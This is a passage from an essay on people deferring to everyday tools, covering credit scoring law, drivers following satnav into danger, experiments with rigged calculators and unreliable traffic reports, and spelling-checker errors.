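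A lender could predict default perfectly and still not know which customers make money. According to Rona-Tas, about two in five American cardholders paid off their balance every month and borrowed at the bank's expense. Someone who defaulted late in a loan might already have paid enough interest to leave the bank with a profit.

### Was scoring legally safe?

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds. The Act's supporters wanted lenders to judge applicants as individuals, and the US Commission on Civil Rights advised against using statistical findings at all. Montgomery Ward, which by then had 26 scorecards from Fair, Isaac, told Congress that its system weighed about a dozen facts together and never rejected anyone because of just one.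 In 1978 Bill Fair told senators that lenders should be free to use race, sex or religion wherever these improved a prediction, but Congress kept the bans.

The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. They gave formal recognition to any scoring system that was "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a system had to

- rest on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period;
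- serve the lender's legitimate business interests in judging creditworthiness;
- use accepted statistical methods, both to build it and to confirm that it worked;
- go through the same checks again from time to time, with adjustments as needed to keep its predictions sound.

A lender did not have to show that the system beat a loan officer.

According to the official commentary on the regulation, banks that used a qualifying system could still face claims of discrimination, contrary to Rona-Tas's statement that the regulation made them "litigation-proof". In a revision of the commentary published in the Federal Register (1995), the Federal Reserve allowed qualifying systems to take age into account, provided that they did not mark down elderly applicants. But it also said that even these systems could be challenged under the "effects test", by which a neutral rule could be unlawful if it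 fell more heavily on a protected group, even unintentionally. The lender could defend the rule by showing that it was related to creditworthiness, but the applicant could still win by pointing to a fairer rule that served the lender just as well.

Scoring did make such cases easier to defend, because a lender could produce figures linking each fact to repayment and show that it had treated all applicants alike. In 1976 the American Bankers Association's magazine told lenders who were not using point-scoring to start "fast, and well", but warned that badly designed systems could also land them in court. Robert Sanderson, who worked at Fair, Isaac, told Poon that the Act had pushed some reluctant lenders into scoring because it let them show that their decisions were consistent. Poon concludes that the law gave lenders a strong reason to buy scoring, although scoring was never a safe harbour.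 Rona-Tas was therefore right that the law encouraged lenders to adopt scoring, but wrong that scoring made them immune.

The 1995 commentary also gave lenders a reason to discourage overrides. It noted that a scoring system generally treats applicants objectively, but that unlawful differences in treatment could arise where staff also used their own discretion. A loan officer who overruled the score for one applicant might have to explain why he had not done so for another.

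The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the regulation in 2011, abolished its effects test in 2026. In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the wording of the Act does not support claims under that test. The change takes effect on 21 July 2026, but it is unclear whether the courts will agree, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Mortgage lenders can still face similar claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws have not changed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The new rule covers loan officers' decisions as well as scores, so it gives scoring no special protection.

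### A number borrowers could not avoid

In the 1980s Fair, Isaac began to build scorecards from the files of credit bureaus, the companies that collect records of people's debts and payments. It first sold the scorecards to lenders. Later the bureaus calculated the scores themselves and sold them individually. A lender with no useful records of its own could now buy a score for almost anyone, and Poon describes how the same general model could serve many lenders. A low score could therefore count against a borrower at several lenders, not just one.

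Mortgage lenders adopted credit scores later. In 1995 Freddie Mac, the government-chartered company that buys home loans from lenders, sent the industry a letter praising the scores. The letter did not require lenders to use them, although Rona-Tas writes that mortgages have required scoring since then. A Freddie Mac official quoted in American Banker's *Credit Scoring's Uses Expand as It Gains Acceptance* said the company did not require scores and probably would not have to, because lenders would see the benefits. An executive at a mortgage insurer with its own risk model objected that a single number should not decide a loan. Scores then became part of the automated systems that mortgage lenders used to approve loans, and borrowers had no practical way to avoid them.

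Most borrowers had never seen their credit score. That began to change when mortgage brokers blamed FICO scores for their customers' rejections. After a 2000 California law and the threat of federal rules, FICO opened a website where people could buy their own scores. It advertised the site during the Super Bowl in January 2003, almost 15 years after bureau scores were introduced.

Lenders check scores against later repayments, and a score that failed completely would cost them money, but those checks happen inside the firms. The spread of credit scoring therefore shows that a tool can become almost impossible to avoid even if the people it affects can never test it. People caught in rain that nobody forecast know that the forecast was wrong, but applicants refused a mortgage cannot prove that they would have repaid it, even though they can buy their score and correct mistakes in the file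 behind it.

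## Accident reports: drivers who followed satnav into danger

Unlike a wrongly refused loan, a bad satnav route sometimes ends in a car crash that police and reporters document. Their reports are the clearest evidence that people follow an everyday tool into danger, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Many of the accidents that newspapers blame on satnav had other causes.

### A collection of 158 incidents

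Nobody seems to keep an official count of these incidents. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, asked police departments and national agencies, including the US National Transportation Safety Board, and found none. They borrowed a method from public health, where researchers use newspapers to study rare events such as collisions between cars and wheelchairs. They searched LexisNexis, a news database, for stories in English published from 2010 onwards, refining their keywords until about two in five results were relevant. This gave them 408 articles. After they removed opinion columns and repeat reports of the same event, 158 were left, each about a different incident.

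Two researchers with degrees in both geography and computer science then coded the articles. They recorded how serious each incident was, what kind it was, the weather, the road surface, whether the driver was local, whether the article mentioned distraction, and what had gone wrong technically. To test the scheme, both coded the same 40 articles. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, so they split the remaining articles between them. They left an entry blank if an article gave too little information, and the accuracy of the other entries depended on the journalists' reporting.

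The 158 incidents killed 52 people, two of them children. The paper's table lists 44 fatal incidents, though its text gives 45. Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries, and more than half caused neither death nor serious injury. Ninety of the incidents were crashes. In 31 cases, or 20%, the driver got stranded or stuck, and 25 ended in a long detour. One group of skiers heading for La Plagne, in the Alps, arrived at Plagne, 715 kilometres away. Seven cases involved driving on the wrong side of the road, and five involved trespass.

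Of these crashes, 57% involved only one vehicle, compared with 15% of a representative sample of American crashes. In 42%, a vehicle hit a building, wall, guardrail or overhead bridge, compared with under 2% of the American sample. Many of these drivers were in lanes too narrow for their vehicles or had tried to pass under a low bridge.

The coders could identify a technical cause in 120 cases:

| Technical cause | Incidents | Share of the 120 |
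|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong facts about a road | 64 | 53% |
| Unclear spoken or displayed instructions | 18 | 15% |
| Unsuitable or unexplained choice of route | 18 | 15% |
| Wrong destination with a similar name | 8 | 7% |
| Place name attached to the wrong spot | 7 | 6% |
| Missing or wrong feature on the map | 5 | 4% |

The maps nearly always showed the roads but lacked information about them, most often their width or surface (30 incidents) or the height of a bridge (17). Only three incidents involved a temporary blockage. A driver can usually see that a lane is narrow or unpaved, so many of these drivers probably had some warning. Lin and colleagues don't report how many could have seen the danger in time.

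The coders judged that 78% of the drivers were away from their home area, excluding the 37% of incidents where they could not tell. One woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." Drivers away from home have less local knowledge to check the satnav against, but they also use satnav more. If 78% of satnav trips were away from home, these drivers would be at no greater risk per trip than locals. If half were, their risk per trip would be about three and a half times as high.

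### Wrong routes, unclear instructions and distraction

Some of the drivers in the collection followed a wrong route given by the satnav, some misunderstood a correct instruction, and some were looking at the device instead of the road. Only the first group was clearly deferring to the satnav.

A British couple and their children spent four days stranded in Australia on an unsealed road that heavy rain had turned to mud. They had assumed the odd route was a shortcut. A driver who trusts the satnav over their own judgment may see a strange road as evidence of a better route rather than as a warning. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest" option on their device and ended up on a little-maintained road in Nevada. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

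In other accidents, the satnav chose a safe route but gave an unclear instruction. One driver, travelling at night, heard an instruction to turn right where a motorway slip road ran beside a railway line, and he turned onto the tracks. Ten kilometres later a train destroyed his car, though he jumped clear. Another driver heard an instruction to take the first left at a roundabout. She took the first opening on the left, which was a motorway exit ramp, and died driving the wrong way.

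Looking at the screen again might not have helped the man on the railway, because the display would have shown the car on the road. Satellite positions are slightly inaccurate, so the software moves the car's symbol to the nearest road on its map. Lin and colleagues think this correction probably played a part in three incidents in which people drove along railway tracks.

Distraction was involved in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half. In five of these, the driver was using a feature that was not essential for navigation, and one of these drivers killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. We can learn little about trust from these deaths, because glancing down at a screen is dangerous even when its directions are right.

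Unclear instructions may have caused some of the remaining 23 fatal incidents, as they did at the roundabout, but the paper does not break the 23 down by cause. It would therefore be wrong to quote 52 as the number of people who died by obeying a satnav.

News stories often blur these differences. Thai PBS World's *GPS leads driver onto motorcycle-only U-turn bridge in Samut Sakhon* (2026) is about an 83-year-old woman who got her car stuck on a narrow ramp. The headline blames the GPS, but the article attributes the mistake to distraction, saying she missed the warning signs while using her satnav. A local vendor said she was the fourth driver to do this and that strangers could easily miss the signs. A coder could reasonably blame the route, the distraction or the signs.

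### What the drivers could see, and who took the blame

In March 2009, Robert Jones, a 43-year-old who drove for a living, followed his satnav up a steep, narrow path at Todmorden in West Yorkshire in broad daylight, according to The Register's *BMW driver follows satnav to edge of cliff* (2009). A fence stopped his car at the edge of a 100-foot drop. He told the Huddersfield Examiner that the satnav had kept showing the path as a road "even as it was getting narrower and steeper, so I just trusted it".

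Jones denied driving without due care and attention, but magistrates convicted him that September. They fined him £370, put six penalty points on his licence and ordered him to pay £500 in costs (Murphy, 2009, *Driver fined after satnav nearly takes him over cliff*). The prosecutor argued that "his eyes and his brain must have been telling him otherwise", according to the motoring blog Driving Spirit.

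The Independent's editorial *Journey's end* welcomed the verdict and said drivers could no longer use the satnav as an excuse. That slightly overstated the verdict's effect, since a magistrates' decision does not bind other courts. But the offence depends on whether someone drove as a competent and careful driver would, and such a driver would not continue up a footpath.

It is harder to say what Alicia Sanchez could have noticed in Death Valley, California, later the same year. Sierra Wave reported that she set off in a four-wheel-drive Jeep on 1 August for an overnight camping trip with her son Carlos and their dog. According to Nevada Appeal's *Boy, 11, dies after getting stranded in Death Valley*, she fixed a flat tyre on the way and drove on, relying on her GPS. The Jeep sank up to its axles in sand. Temperatures in the area reached 117°F (47°C).

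*Death by GPS in the desert* (Knudson, 2011) draws on the report of the ranger who found Sanchez about five days later. Sanchez told the ranger that she had been following her GPS. She and Carlos had walked ten miles without finding help and had run out of water, and Carlos had died. Early news reports gave his age as 11, but park officials said he was six.

She could see the desert around her but had no easy way of knowing how old the map was. KUNC (2011) described the route as an abandoned mining road. A ranger named Callagan suspected that satnav companies were using old maps that still showed roads closed long ago. He and Matt Rinaldi, who maintained road data for the satnav maker TomTom, went through the company's maps and changed or deleted more than 150 roads in Death Valley. UPI's *Fatality in Death Valley prompts warning* (2009) quotes a park spokesman as saying that simple precautions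 could have prevented the tragedy. No court seems to have ruled on who was to blame.

Philip Paxson had far less warning. On a dark, wet night in September 2022, he was driving home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, through a housing development he did not know well. A bridge there had collapsed in 2013 and nobody had repaired it. His Jeep fell about 20 feet off the edge, and he drowned. Fortune (2023) reported that state troopers found no barriers or warning signs. The troopers also said that neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge, and that the original developer's company no longer existed.

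Paxson's widow sued Google in 2023, along with companies she says were responsible for the bridge. She alleges that he was using Google Maps and that it directed him across. According to the lawsuit, another resident reported the collapse to Google twice in autumn 2020, and Google acknowledged her messages but left the route unchanged. The family's lawyers also argue that Google should have known from its own traffic data that no cars had crossed since 2013. A Google spokesman told Schoenbaum, of the Associated Press, that the company aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit.

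In November 2024, three men on their way to a wedding in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh died when their car fell from an unfinished bridge. Floods had reportedly brought down part of the bridge earlier that year. Locals knew to avoid it, but the men came from elsewhere and there were no barricades or signs, according to the BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps*. The police believed Google Maps had led the men there, and opened a case of culpable homicide against four engineers from the state's road department and an unnamed Google Maps official. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* reported that the road department then put up barriers and Google removed the route from its map.

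The chance that a check would reveal the error (d in the checking rule) was close to 1 for Jones, and the check took no effort because he only had to believe what he saw through the windscreen. At the two bridges, d was probably close to zero for a stranger driving normally in the dark. All these drivers followed a route without checking it, but Jones also ignored clear evidence against it. The authorities held him responsible, while in the bridge cases the police and the widow tried to hold the people in charge of the map and the road responsible.

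How much responsibility a map company should bear for such deaths is unsettled. Ashish Nair, a former Google Maps employee who founded another mapping platform, told the BBC that Google's terms of service require drivers to use their own judgement, and that no company can keep up with every road change. He added that Google prioritises complaints about heavy traffic or from the authorities. A resident's warning about a quiet road would presumably wait longer. Other commentators on the Indian case, in Outlook Business' *Google Maps' Wrong Direction in UP Accident Triggers Accountability Debate*, put more of the blame on authorities that fail to block off dangerous roads.

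The argument from the terms of service is strong against someone like Jones. It is much weaker at an unlit bridge with no barrier, where a driver can't see any sign of danger to judge by. Saima Khan, an Indian lawyer, suggested a better test to the BBC. She said Indian law protects platforms that only pass on other people's information, but Google might still be negligent if it had received correct information in time and failed to act. The messages from Hickory in 2020 would matter as evidence under such a test, although an American court would apply its own law.

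Drivers were still following satnav into danger in 2026. In January a van driver in Thailand followed directions under a bridge and into floodwater that looked shallow, according to The Thaiger's *Rama 2 Flood Rescue*. The van began to float, and the police rescued all five people inside. In February an Amazon driver in Essex followed GPS directions onto the Broomway, a path across tidal mud flats that the coastguard says people should attempt only on foot and with a guide. The Indian Express reported in *GPS error leaves Amazon driver stranded on Britain's deadliest tidal path* that he got out safely. Pujol (2026), in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*, recalls that Google apologised for a route that sent motorists onto a dirt track in the Mojave Desert in 2023. A sheriff in Arizona issued another warning about Google Maps in summer 2026.

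### Why the reports give no rate

The well-documented death of Carlos Sanchez is enough to prove that following a satnav unchecked can kill. It is much harder to work out how often drivers defer to a satnav when its route is wrong, and collecting more news stories would not help much.

In the collection, 28% of incidents involved a death. That share is probably too high, because journalists prefer to report fatal accidents over those that only cause inconvenience. But when a driver dies alone, there may be nobody left to say that a satnav was involved. Lin and colleagues point out that these two biases have opposite effects on the figure. They note that 97% of their articles came from five countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Drivers in trouble also have a motive to blame the device. A man caught driving more than ten kilometres the wrong way along an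 Australian highway said his satnav was at fault.

The bigger gap is that nobody counts the drivers who ignore a bad instruction. In September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent drivers down a single-track road. The traffic trapped people in three villages, as Loupia (2026) reported in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*. Drivers who ignored the app and stayed on the A9 didn't make the news because their journeys were ordinary.

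The number of news stories depends on five things multiplied together:

stories = satnav trips × share of trips with a dangerous instruction × share of those drivers who follow it × share of followers who come to harm × share of those accidents that reach the news

The share of drivers who follow the instruction is the one that measures deference. Very different values of it can produce the same number of stories, as these invented figures show:

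| | Drivers who often obey | Drivers who rarely obey |
|---|---|---|
| Satnav trips | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Trips with a dangerous instruction | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Drivers who follow it | 500 (50%) | 500 (0.5%) |
| Followers who come to harm | 50 | 50 |
| Accidents that reach the news | 10 | 10 |

A newspaper reader would see ten accidents in either case, but half the drivers in the first column follow a dangerous instruction, compared with one in 200 in the second.

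Counting safe trips would help show how dangerous it is to use satnav, but not how often drivers defer to it. According to the BBC, Google Maps handles about 50 million searches a day in India alone, so fatal accidents must be very rare per journey. Lin and colleagues add that satnav has probably saved many lives by directing people to emergency services and keeping them from getting lost. Even so, drivers may be following every instruction without checking it, and staying safe because nearly all the routes are good. To measure deference, researchers have to give everyone in a group the same wrong directions, in a setting where nobody can get hurt, and count how many follow them.

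## Experiments with wrong calculators and wrong directions

Experimenters have secretly built errors into calculators and traffic reports to measure how often people notice them. The errors have to be secret because people who expect mistakes look for them, but this also leaves participants with little reason to be suspicious.

### A grandmother aged 60

*When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) reports three experiments with 482 American undergraduates, 362 of whom got a rigged calculator. The researchers told the students they were trying out a tutoring program. The students answered maths questions on a computer, which also showed a simple calculator for some of the questions.

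In the first experiment, 120 of the 240 students had a calculator that added 15% to the answer on two of the six problems. It worked properly on the other four so that students could get used to it. The first of the two problems was 1994 − 1942. Half of the students saw only the subtraction, and the other half were asked the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. The right answer is 52, but the calculator displayed 60. Students could see the mistake without doing the whole subtraction because, as CSIRO's *Do you trust your calculator too much* points out, the last digits, 4 and 2, rule out an answer ending in zero.

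LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious on a problem if they typed in the whole calculation and then either entered the correct answer instead of the displayed one or typed the calculation again. On the first problem, only 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator (21%) showed suspicion. On the second problem, 6,766 ÷ 12, the calculator displayed 648 instead of 563.83, and 8 of 109 users (7%) showed suspicion. Students with an accurate calculator almost never retyped a calculation, so the retyping was probably a reaction to the wrong answers rather than a habit.

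These percentages leave out students who did the problem without the calculator. Of all 120 students with a rigged calculator, 74 (62%) used it for the subtraction and showed no suspicion.

At the end, students could leave general feedback on a page, and four of the 120 said they had doubted the calculator. More probably had doubts, because the page had no question about this. For some students, the experimenters delayed each answer by four seconds, hoping they would estimate it in the meantime. The delay made no detectable difference.

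### A grandmother aged 114

LaCour and colleagues then tried larger errors on 61 people in pilot tests. Suspicion rose substantially only when the calculator added 120%, which made the grandmother 114. They used the 120% error in the second experiment, with 120 students at another university, and in the third, with 122 students who could win a small prize. They also added two answers that broke a basic rule of arithmetic. One had the wrong sign, and the other was greater than 1 although both numbers being multiplied were less than 1.

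The table gives the share of calculator users who showed suspicion on each problem.

| Problem | Right answer | Answer displayed | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60, then 114 | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648, then about 1,240 | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | not used | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | not used | 26% | 38% |

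Half of the students had seen only the bare sum, so we can't conclude that about 40% believed in a 114-year-old grandmother. In the second experiment, the odds of suspicion were about eight times as high among students who got the problems in words. The wording had made no detectable difference in the first experiment, probably because 60 is a plausible age for a grandmother. When LaCour and colleagues analysed the three experiments together, the larger errors raised suspicion only among students who had the problems in words. Knowing something about the subject therefore helps people to catch a wrong answer, but only if the error is large enough to make the answer implausible. The division problem was about the cost of an hour of tuition, and few students may have known what that should be.

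All the students took a 28-question numeracy test, and in every experiment those with higher scores were more likely to be suspicious of the calculator's wrong answers. Students who got five more questions right had odds of suspicion about 2.7 times as high in the first experiment and 1.8 times as high in the second. But high scorers used the calculator as much as the others, even for −9 × −7.

Students who noticed the first error did not use the calculator detectably less afterwards, so they showed no sign of the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found. The difference may be because students who gave up the calculator would have had to do the sums by hand.

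The second and third experiments also included a question with no planted error, in which students had to find the value of −5.25². The answer is negative because the squaring comes before the minus sign. Only 16 of 242 students got it right. Most used the calculator to multiply 5.25 by itself and then wrongly gave a positive answer. The calculator's result was correct, so the display showed no sign of their mistake.

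### Did payment make students more careful?

In the third experiment, LaCour and colleagues told students that a draw among the top 15% of performers would award $5 gift cards to 12 of them. Students in this experiment averaged 16.6 on the numeracy test, compared with 14.4 in the first two, but they were not significantly more suspicious than students in the second. LaCour and colleagues conclude that a lack of motivation does not explain the missed errors.

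The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The researchers did not randomly assign students to be paid or unpaid, and two-thirds of the students in the earlier experiments attended a different university, which could account for some of the gap in test scores. The prizes totaled $60, or about 49 cents per student. After allowing for wording and numeracy, the odds of suspicion were about 1.75 times as high in the third experiment as in the second, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 4. That estimate is so imprecise that payment may have done nothing or helped a good deal. Higher pay did make people more careful in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments.

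### Adults who learned arithmetic without calculators

Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) reported that the research suggested reliance on technology could be undermining students' basic skills. The experiments could not test this because they did not compare students who grew up with calculators to students who did not. LaCour and colleagues say that a controlled experiment on the question would be prohibitive or impossible.

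Around 1980, in a study of how people estimate, Robert Reys and colleagues gave a rigged calculator to students and adults who were good at estimating. The participants estimated an answer before checking it on the calculator. They usually accepted the calculator's wrong answer and assumed that their own estimate was at fault. The adults had learned arithmetic before pocket calculators went on sale, so people can defer to a calculator without having grown up with one. The study doesn't show whether deference has become more common since, because its problems, errors and participants differed from those in later studies.

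Reys's participants also came closer to deference in the strict sense, because they had just worked out a figure of their own and gave it up for the one on the display. Most of the students in 2019 probably had no figure of their own to compare with the display.

Giving up the estimate may have been reasonable. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a good estimator is this far out one time in 20, that people mistype a sum one time in 50, and that a calculator malfunctions one time in a million. If the estimate and the display disagree, the estimate is 2.5 times as likely to be wrong as the typing, and a malfunction is very unlikely. The sensible response is to type the sum again. If the same answer comes up, a typing mistake becomes much less likely, and the person should normally drop the estimate. That is nearly always right outside a laboratory, but retyping doesn't expose a rigged calculator,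 because it gives the same wrong answer again.

This is a defence of participants who typed the sum again and then accepted the calculator's answer. It is a weaker defence of the students in the first 2019 experiment, because nearly four in five of those who used the calculator for the subtraction neither retyped it nor corrected the answer. The students also had a small hint that something might go wrong, since they thought they were testing unfinished software.

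But those students also had very little to lose. They took part for course credit, and a wrong age for an imaginary grandmother harmed nobody. Under the checking rule, even a check of a few seconds isn't worth making when L is close to zero. The low rates of suspicion are therefore weak evidence of how carefully the same students would check a tax return or a drug dose. The fluorouracil death shows that professionals can miss a wrong figure when a life depends on it, but we can't estimate from one case how often this happens.

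The experiments give better evidence about whether people notice errors than about whether they trust the device. A student who copied down 60 may have trusted the calculator, or may have wanted to finish and leave. LaCour and colleagues did not ask students how much they trusted it. They also did not show other students the same wrong answers on a printed sheet or from a classmate, so nobody can tell from the results whether a calculator has more authority than any other source.

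### Drivers with unreliable traffic reports

Researchers in Seattle did measure trust, and they offered drivers more money. Their 1997 paper, *Driver acceptance of unreliable traffic information in familiar and unfamiliar settings* (Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz), examined how accurate traffic information has to be for drivers to trust and use it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Driver Reaction To Unreliable Traffic Information* (1995) had warned that in some fields a single bad experience is enough to put people off a service.

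The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) gives the full account. Forty-eight people who knew Seattle drove through it in a simulator, with video of the road on one screen and a map on another. They also drove through an invented place called New City, which had the same road network rotated 90 degrees. Each trip had seven stages. Before choosing a road for the next stage, drivers had to ask the system whether traffic on that road was light or heavy. The video then showed them whether the report was right.

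All the reports were accurate on the first two trips. On the last two, some drivers got five accurate reports out of seven (71%) and others got three (43%). Drivers started each trip with a possible bonus of $15. They lost half of what remained whenever they ran into heavy traffic, and smaller amounts for choosing slower roads.

Drivers' trust fell when reports were wrong, and fell further in the group whose reports were 43% accurate. It rose again after accurate reports, though not always all the way. On average, drivers in the 43% group ended up more confident in themselves than in the system. Yet drivers asked an unreliable system for more reports than a fully accurate one, about 35 a trip compared with 27. They trusted the system about equally after a false report of heavy traffic, which might only send them on a detour, and after a false report of light traffic, which could send them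 into a jam.

Drivers also lost more of their bonus when the reports were inaccurate, but this doesn't measure how gullible they were, because even a driver who acted sensibly on a false report could lose money. The ratings are more informative and suggest people adjust their trust to a tool's reliability when they can see its errors. The Federal Highway Administration advised designers to aim for accuracy above 71%. The experiment didn't test any accuracy levels between 43% and 71%, so it could not show where drivers would stop accepting the system.

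Local knowledge made drivers do worse. Even with perfectly accurate reports, they lost an average of $10.34 a trip in Seattle, compared with $8.67 in New City. They asked for about as many reports in both places but were more confident in their own judgement in Seattle. The researchers suggest that drivers discounted the reports in favour of what they already believed about Seattle's traffic. If so, they did worse because they overrode a tool that was right. The same confidence could save a local driver from a collapsed bridge that is still on the map, as it did for people who lived near the one in Uttar Pradesh.

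Earlier studies disagreed about whether drivers accept less route advice when they know the area, according to the Federal Highway Administration. In 1991 Bonsall and Parry gave people route advice in an invented road network and measured its quality by comparing the advised route's travel time with the fastest possible time. People accepted less advice as its quality fell, and also as they got to know the network. The same year, Allen and colleagues used a real network in southern California and found that familiarity made no difference, though perhaps none of their drivers knew the area well.

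Unlike drivers who follow a satnav up a footpath, drivers in the Seattle experiment received traffic reports and chose their own roads, and they could not see anything that contradicted a report until they had committed to a road. The experiment therefore can't show what share of drivers would obey a dangerous instruction when the danger was in plain view.

Drivers in the simulator also found out about every false report on the roads they took, whereas most of the students with calculators missed the planted errors. If people judge a tool by the errors they notice, its apparent error rate is

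apparent error rate = true error rate × share of errors noticed

If users noticed errors as rarely as the first group of students noticed the wrong age, a tool that was wrong one time in 20 would seem to them to be wrong only about one time in 100. They could match their trust to what they had seen and still rely on the tool too much.

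## Experiments and error counts: spelling and grammar checkers

In the calculator experiments, students had to work out part of the sum themselves to see that the display was wrong. A spelling checker's mistakes are easier to find because they stay on the page, where a writer can see them by rereading carefully. Writers still miss many of them, and in one experiment good writers missed more errors with a checker on than with it off. But checkers also remove a great many misspellings, especially for people who spell badly.

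### False alarms and missed errors

A checker can mark correct text as wrong, and the writer may then introduce an error by changing it (a commission error). It can also fail to mark an error, and the writer may then overlook it (an omission error).

Microsoft Word missed the error in "Go ahead with the complete role-out". The writer meant "roll-out", but Word did not mark "role" because it is a real word. Word also flagged a correct sentence, "Multiple regression was run". Multiple regression is a statistical method that predicts one quantity from several others. Word underlined "regression" and suggested "regressions". If the writer accepted this, Word then underlined "was" and suggested "were". The result, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical and gets no marks, but it means that someone ran several analyses instead of one.

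A checker can wrongly correct one word and miss an error in another in the same sentence. In a test by University of Pittsburgh researchers, a letter said that a candidate named Bales "has proven himself in similar rolls". The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the software suggested "have", apparently because it treated the "s" in "Bales" as a plural, but missed "rolls", which should have been "roles".

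Spell-checkers that rely on a word list miss any slip that produces another listed word. *Spellchecking by computer* explains that some checkers store every form of a word, while others store only stems such as "doubt" and strip off the endings before looking a word up. Both methods miss these slips. Grammar checkers caught only some of the errors that spell-checkers missed. A researcher named Kies tested Word 2003 on the 20 most common grammar errors, and it found six and gave wrong advice about two of those six.

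Microsoft later built a checker that also used a word's context. Its developers tried it on a comic poem full of correctly spelled wrong words, much like Jerrold Zar's. The checker caught only four errors, and for one of them it suggested "for" in place of "four", according to Microsoft's *update people still smarter than computers*. The developers replied that people practically never write "eye" for "I" by accident, and that they had designed the feature for mistakes people really make. That is a fair defence, since a poem written to defeat a checker is poor evidence of how well it handles ordinary letters.

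How well checkers work also varies by product and user. *CSD Professor and Two Graduating Seniors Publish Research*, from Marymount Manhattan College, describes a test of five leading programs on common misspellings and easily confused words. The programs were very inconsistent, both in what they marked and in whether their suggestions were right. People writing in a second language may fare worst. *Building a pedagogic spellchecker for L2 learners of Spanish* cites research showing that checkers designed for native speakers put learners at a disadvantage. Learners are also less likely to recognise that a suggested word is wrong.

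### Sixty-five students and a business letter

In 2005 Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at Pittsburgh, and his colleagues published an experiment that separated the two kinds of mistake. They asked 65 students, 33 undergraduates and 32 graduates, to correct a business letter in Word 2003. The checker was on for 37 of them and off for the other 28. The letter contained 15 planted items:

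- five errors that Word marked;
- five errors that Word did not mark;
- five correct passages that Word marked as wrong.

With permission, the researchers took the students' verbal scores on university entrance tests from school records. They split the undergraduates and the graduates at the median score, which gave 33 stronger and 32 weaker writers. They then counted how many items of each type were wrong in the finished letter. They expected the checker to help everyone with the errors it marked, and its false alarms to mislead only the weaker writers.

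| Planted item | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Error that Word marked | Stronger writers did much better | Both groups improved, and the weaker writers caught up |
| Error that Word did not mark | Stronger writers did much better | Stronger writers left about twice as many, and did no better than weaker writers |
| Correct passage that Word marked | The two groups did about equally well | Both groups did far worse |

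False alarms fooled strong and weak writers alike. Graduate students did no better overall than undergraduates.

With the checker off, the stronger writers found many of the errors that the software did not mark, so they had the skill to find them. With it on, similar students missed about twice as many of these errors. The chance of catching them (d in the checking rule) therefore fell without any loss of ability.

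Galletta and colleagues thought that the stronger writers had relied on the software and stopped looking for errors themselves. The students may instead have spent their time and attention on the ten places Word had marked, leaving less for the rest of the letter. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured only the finished letters, not what the students believed or where they looked. Both count as omission errors, but telling people that checkers are fallible might help with the first, while fewer false alarms would help with the second.

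Students of similar ability behaved differently depending on whether the marks were on the screen, so the problem probably lies partly in how the software presents its advice. Galletta told reporters, "It's not a software problem, it's a behavior problem," which seems too hard on the writers.

The students were also correcting someone else's letter, so they could not always know what the writer had meant, which may have made a false alarm harder to reject. Whoever wrote "Multiple regression was run", for example, would know how many analyses there had been. But writers tend to read what they meant to write, so they might be worse than these students at spotting "role-out".

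The San Mateo Daily Journal gave different figures, from an earlier stage of the research with 33 undergraduates. The stronger writers averaged five errors without the software and 16 with it. These figures are not part of the 2005 results, in which nobody could get more than 15 planted items wrong.

### Why the mix of errors matters

Galletta and colleagues planted equal numbers of the three kinds of item so that they could compare them. In ordinary writing, a checker may mark many real errors for each one it misses and each false alarm it raises, so the experiment doesn't show that people write better letters with the checker off.

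The next table uses entirely invented figures to illustrate how much this matters. It assumes that a writer working alone leaves 30% of errors uncorrected. With a checker, the same writer leaves 5% of marked errors and 60% of unmarked ones, and accepts half of the false alarms.

| | Equal mix | Mostly simple typing slips |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker marks | 5 | 10 |
| Errors it misses | 5 | 2 |
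| False alarms | 5 | 1 |
| Mistakes left with the checker off | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Mistakes left with the checker on | 5.75 | 2.2 |

The writer behaves the same way in both columns and is twice as likely to overlook an unmarked error when the checker is on. Yet the checker nearly doubles the number of mistakes in the first letter and cuts the number in the second by more than a third.

The mistakes may also differ in how much harm they do. Undergraduates who read an essay thought less of its author's abilities if it contained misspellings of the kind that a checker normally catches. A writer who ends up with one "role-out" instead of several of these is probably better off, unless the remaining mistake changes a price or a dose.

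### Who gains most

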